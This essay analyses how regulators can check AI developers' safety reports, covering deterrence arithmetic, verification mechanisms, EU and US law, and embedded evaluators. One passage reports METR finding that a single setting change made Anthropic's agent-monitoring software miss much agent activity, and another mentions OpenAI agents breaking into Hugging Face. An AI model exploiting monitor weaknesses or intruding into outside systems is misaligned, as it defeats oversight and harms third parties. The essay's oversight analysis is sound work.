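When half of a test is kept secret, the regulator can learn how much a developer gained from seeing the other half, but only if somebody runs both halves on the system that customers get. The regulator can check a developer's report by rerunning the test or by looking at the developer's records, and each method exposes different things. A second run on new prompts could show that A fails 2.5% of the time, not 1%, but it wouldn't show that C's developer left out a result it had for hazard 3, or that A was the best of 27 variants. To find those things out, the regulator needs the records or the people who keep them.

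### How much checking deters a false report

Suppose a false report brings a developer a gain of G. The regulator audits a share a of all reports, an audit exposes a false one with probability d, and the fine is F. A developer that lies expects to pay a × d × F, so lying loses money on average if

a × d × F > G.

A developer with a turnover of €10 billion might gain €100 million from a false report. The EU can fine it up to 3% of turnover, or €300 million. The expected fine can exceed the gain only if the chance of an audit, multiplied by the chance that the audit exposes the false report, is more than one third. If audits always expose a false report, the regulator has to audit more than a third of reports. If they expose it half the time, it has to audit more than two thirds. If they expose it less than a third of the time, even auditing every report isn't enough.

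If a developer caught misreporting also loses the gain, the condition for deterrence becomes a × d × (F + G) > G. With a fine three times the gain, a × d then has to exceed only a quarter instead of a third. Mistaken findings weaken deterrence, because an honest developer might be fined too. If an audit wrongly condemns an honest report with probability f, the condition is a × (d − f) × F > G.

The chance d that an audit exposes a lie depends on the size of the lie. Suppose C's developer reports a failure rate of 2% on hazard 3, and the regulator reruns the test with 100 trials and calls the report false if it sees six or more failures. An honest report fails this check about 1.5% of the time. If the true rate is 10%, the check exposes the lie 94% of the time, and auditing 36% of reports is enough to deter it. If the true rate is 5%, the check exposes the lie only 38% of the time, and the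 regulator has to audit 90% of reports to deter a lie worth the same amount to the developer. With 400 trials and a similar risk of condemning an honest report, the chance of exposing the smaller lie rises to about 90%, so the regulator can audit less often if it runs more trials in each audit.

### Checking only the winner

A public body that buys one system doesn't have to check every claim. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, study a decision-maker with one prize to give, such as a research grant. Each candidate knows how much good it would do with the prize. The decision-maker doesn't know this, but can find out at a cost. There are no fines, so a candidate caught lying only loses the prize.

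They prove that the best rule names a favoured candidate and a threshold in advance. If no other candidate claims to be above the threshold, the favoured one wins without a check. Otherwise the decision-maker checks whoever makes the highest claim, after subtracting the cost of checking, and gives that candidate the prize if the claim is true. To find the threshold, let t be a candidate's value, F(t) its cumulative distribution and c the cost of checking the favoured candidate. The cutoff t* solves

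∫ F(t) dt = c, with the integral running from the lowest possible value to t*,

and the threshold is t* − c.

Suppose each of three systems has a failure rate that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20%, and t is the number of percentage points by which a rate falls below 20%. If a check costs as much as a 2.5-point reduction in failure rate is worth, t* is 10. The body then buys the favoured system without checking it, unless another developer reports a rate below 10%.

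| Rule | Average failure rate of the chosen system | Checks per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Pick without checking | 10% | 0 |
| Favoured system and threshold | 5.3% | 0.75 |
| Always check the best claim | 5.0% | 1 |

No developer gains by lying under this rule. If the favoured developer's rivals all report 10% or more, it wins whatever it reports. In every other case, the regulator checks the winner.

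However, a developer can gain by being hard to check. If checking A costs 5 points and checking the others costs 2.5, A becomes the favoured system, and its rivals now need a rate below 8.4% to challenge it. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that candidates therefore have a reason to raise the cost of checking them. A regulator that used this rule would have to penalise developers for obstructing audits.

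The rule also works better for a purchase than for a ranking, because a check on first place wouldn't catch a developer that lies its way from fifth place to third. Broad tiers may help. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, consider a winner who can be punished only mildly for a false claim. With many candidates, the best rule shortlists everyone who claims to be above a threshold, adds some of those below, and draws the winner at random. Nobody then gains by exaggerating beyond the threshold.

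### Checking one hazard

An audit of a single hazard can reveal more than one result. In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019), a firm wants to know a programmer's total skill in mathematics and coding but can test only one of them. It learns both by letting the programmer choose the probability of each test.

The same method works for a safety score that adds up two hazards. Suppose a system fails 2% of the time on one hazard and 8% on the other, which puts it 18 and 12 points below the 20% ceiling. Its developer reports that 60% of the total margin comes from the first hazard, so the regulator checks that hazard with 60% probability. If it finds a margin of 18 points, it infers from the reported share that the other margin is 12.

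The developer might instead claim that the two margins are equal. The regulator then checks each hazard half the time. It infers a total of 36 points when it checks the first and 24 when it checks the second. The average is 30, the true total, so the developer gains nothing by lying.

This works for a weighted average but not for every scoring rule. Carroll and Egorov show that full learning is possible if an improvement on one hazard is worth no more when the other hazard is already under control, and impossible if it is worth more.

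A score based on the worst hazard fails for that reason. A system with a rate of 0% on the first hazard and 20% on the second gets the worst possible score if its developer is honest, so the developer has nothing to lose by claiming 0% on both. To deter that lie, the regulator must never check the first hazard on a system that claims 0% on both, because that check would not expose it. Another system may have the reverse rates, so the regulator must never check the second hazard either. A licence with a separate limit for each hazard has the same problem. A fine larger than the gain from lying solves it, because a regulator that checks one of the two hazards at random catches the lie half the time.

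This theory assumes that a check reveals the exact failure rate, but real tests have sampling noise. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) finds that truthful reporting becomes much harder to achieve when checks are noisy. The theory also requires that the developer know its own failure rates and that the regulator be able to test whichever hazard it draws, which rules out hazard 4.

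### Setting a stricter limit than the regulator wants

Sometimes a regulator can't tell that a developer has manipulated a test, but the manipulation costs the developer money. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) uses emissions tests as its main example. The regulator wants to approve products that meet a standard, and manufacturers can secretly make a product look better at a cost that grows with the size of the change. That cost may include the expected fine, which depends on audits.

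A regulator can allow for faking by setting the official limit stricter than the standard it cares about. Suppose a licence is worth €60 million, the regulator wants to approve systems that fail less than 5% of the time, and faking an improvement of one percentage point costs €20 million. The regulator sets the limit at 2%. A developer whose system fails more than 5% of the time would have to spend more than the licence is worth to fake a 2% failure rate, so it doesn't apply. Developers whose systems fail between 2% and 5% of the time fake a 2% rate and get the licence, as the regulator intended.

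The table shows how the best test changes as faking gets easier, if true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 20% and the regulator's gain or loss from approving a system is proportional to how far its true rate is from 5%.

| Cost of faking one point | Official limit | Systems below 5% | Systems above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | 2% | always approved | never approved |
| €10 million | 0% | always approved | up to 17% chance if the rate is below 6% |
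| €3 million | 0% | 50% chance of approval | up to 25% chance if the rate is below 10% |
| nothing | no useful limit | rejected | rejected |

In the middle rows, the regulator gives some unsafe systems a small chance of approval so that their developers don't find it worthwhile to fake a better result. When faking is free, the regulator learns nothing from the test unless it can detect the faking, in which case it can discount a score by the amount of manipulation it finds.

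This works for licensing but makes ranking harder, because every system between 2% and 5% ends up with the same score. It also wastes money. In the first row, a developer with a true rate of 4% spends €40 million making a safe system look safer. I doubt that a public authority could defend a rule that relies on honest companies cheating, but the calculation shows that once faking is cheap enough, no pass mark can make up for it.

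### Comparing a report with an outside signal

The regulator may have indirect evidence of the truth, such as user complaints. *Data Reliability Scoring* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use such evidence to judge whether a dataset is accurate, even if nobody knows how closely the evidence follows the truth.

Suppose a developer labels 1,000 of its system's responses as safe or unsafe, and the regulator runs them through a cheap automatic screen. 200 of the responses are actually unsafe. The screen flags 60% of the unsafe responses and 10% of the safe ones, though the regulator doesn't know these figures. A dishonest developer labels half of the unsafe responses as safe.

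| Developer's label | Honest: flagged | Honest: not flagged | Dishonest: flagged | Dishonest: not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80 | 720 | 140 | 760 |
| Unsafe | 120 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

The proposed Gram determinant score treats each row as a vector, with counts divided by 1,000, and measures the area the two vectors span (or the volume, if there are more labels). The area is 0.08 for the honest labels and 0.04 for the dishonest ones, because mixing up the labels makes the two groups look more alike. A better screen would multiply both areas by the same number, so the order of the two sets of labels doesn't depend on the quality of the screen.

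The score compares reports about the *same* responses, so it can't rank developers. If 5% of a safer system's responses are unsafe, perfectly honest labels get an area of about 0.024, which is lower than the dishonest developer's 0.04. A regulator could instead use the score to choose between a developer's labels and an outside scorer's labels for the same system.

Chen and colleagues also prove that no score works if the signal can't distinguish between the possible true values, and that no score can always show which of two reports contains fewer errors. They tested their own score on artificial noise, a standard image collection and employment data, so nobody yet knows how well it works on safety results.

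### What the law requires

The €300 million fine in the example comes from the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum for a developer of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, refuses access to a model, or gives "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request. "Incomplete" matters for C because it covers a result that the developer has but leaves out, though only if the Commission has requested the information. A misleading report on a company's website could lead to a fine only if it breaks another of the Act's rules.

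The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate models itself or through independent experts. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The AI Office may use it to check compliance when the information it requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The deterrence condition requires routine audits of randomly chosen reports, which neither ground clearly covers.

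Once the European Commission starts an evaluation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's parameters. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, which addresses the concern that private test prompts leak to the developer. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, and for some developers the delay would cost more than a fine.

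The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, so an incident or a former employee could also expose a lie in that time. If there is a 10% chance of that each year, the chance over five years is 41%. That exceeds the one third needed in the example even without any audits, provided the developer gives as much weight to a fine in five years as to one today.

The American laws rely more on publication. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), took effect in January 2026 and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers amended the bill to exempt statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exemption protects a developer whose test result was misleading by chance, but the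 state may need internal records to show that a developer knew its statement was false or misleading.

New York's RAISE Act prohibits false or misleading statements. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

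| Law | False reports it covers | Maximum penalty | Largest gain it deters if the regulator catches a third of lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to the Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | €100 million, for a turnover of €10 billion |
| SB 53 | materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million | about $330,000 |
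| RAISE Act | materially false or misleading statements in required disclosures | $1 million, then $3 million | about $330,000, then $1 million |

If a lie is worth $100 million, a $1 million penalty doesn't deter it, even if the states catch every lie. Developers also risk lawsuits and lost customers, which may matter more than the penalty. But if those are the main deterrents, the states need to make sure lies become public.

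Neither California nor New York requires outside audits. Steptoe notes that California dropped them from earlier proposals, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York did too. New York requires a basic report for each new model, but the report doesn't have to contain a safety result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists its contents, which include a release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers have further duties, but California keeps their summaries of risks from internal use confidential, so buyers can't check those.

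If developers choose what their reports contain, they may report more vaguely as checking gets easier. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender who issues a public report to a large audience, each member of which decides whether to verify it. When verification becomes easier, the sender's best response is to publish a vaguer report. A regulator can prevent this by specifying which results a report must contain.

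### Letting evaluators in

Most outside evaluators test a model through the same kind of interface that customers use. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue for giving evaluators access like an employee's, usually inside the developer's offices. Evaluators could then read logs, interview staff and follow up on anything odd. They could find out whether C's developer has a result for hazard 3, and they might learn from an engineer about a hazard that has no test.

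Two such assessments took place in 2026. In March, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting caused the company's software to misclassify the agents' activity, so that much less of it was likely to be monitored. METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

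In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Neither visit tried to verify a published safety score, so while the visits show that access helps evaluators find problems, they don't show how often it would expose a false report.

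The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details but not findings that merely look bad. They mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. I think such a clause would defeat the purpose for ranking, because a developer could withhold a bad result, as it can with its own tests.

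Access burdens both developers and evaluators. Developers have to vet visitors and supply computers, and they risk losing trade secrets. They can reduce that risk by temporarily barring evaluators from joining a competitor. Few organisations are qualified to do the work, and an evaluator who spends months at one company isn't testing others. While participation is voluntary, a developer that grants access also takes legal and reputational risks that a more secretive rival avoids.

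### Who pays the evaluator?

An evaluator that a developer chooses and pays may lose its client by reporting bad news. Illinois's SB 315 will test how much this matters, because it requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. In the EU, the Commission appoints the experts. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The rule doesn't automatically exclude experts with such ties, perhaps because a ban would leave very few.

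The best evidence comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and three other economists published an experiment in 2013 in which some factories instead had randomly assigned auditors, paid from a central fund, whose readings were sometimes checked. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The randomly assigned auditors were more truthful, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

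Evaluators also depend on what employees feel able to tell them. Charnock and colleagues point out that staff may tell an onsite evaluator more in informal conversation than through official channels, and may share concerns they haven't raised with management.

An employee could lose their job for such openness. If a developer fired a researcher for giving an evaluator sensitive information, outsiders might not be able to tell whether the company was protecting its secrets or punishing criticism. Either way, other employees might hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. A developer and an evaluator could avoid some of these problems by agreeing in writing, before an assessment starts, on what staff may share and with whom. California protects whistleblowers employed by AI developers, but not contractors, and the final RAISE Act leaves out such protections.

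### What would show that checking works

A regulator could run an experiment like the one in Gujarat. There are too few large developers to divide into two groups, so it would have to randomise by report. It would tell developers which half of their reports it will audit, then rerun the tests for both halves. If audits deter lies, the announced half should contain fewer false figures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of false reports from 20% to 5%, the regulator would need about 75 independent reports in each half, and more if each developer tends to be consistently honest or consistently dishonest. It could run this experiment only once or twice before developers came to expect the unannounced checks.

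Audits may find nothing false because developers are honest or because auditors miss false figures. To tell these apart, the regulator could plant false figures in a set of records and count how many the auditors find. If they find 12 out of 20, the detection rate is about 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. At the lower end of that range, a €300 million fine would deter a lie worth €100 million only if the regulator audited at least 92% of reports.
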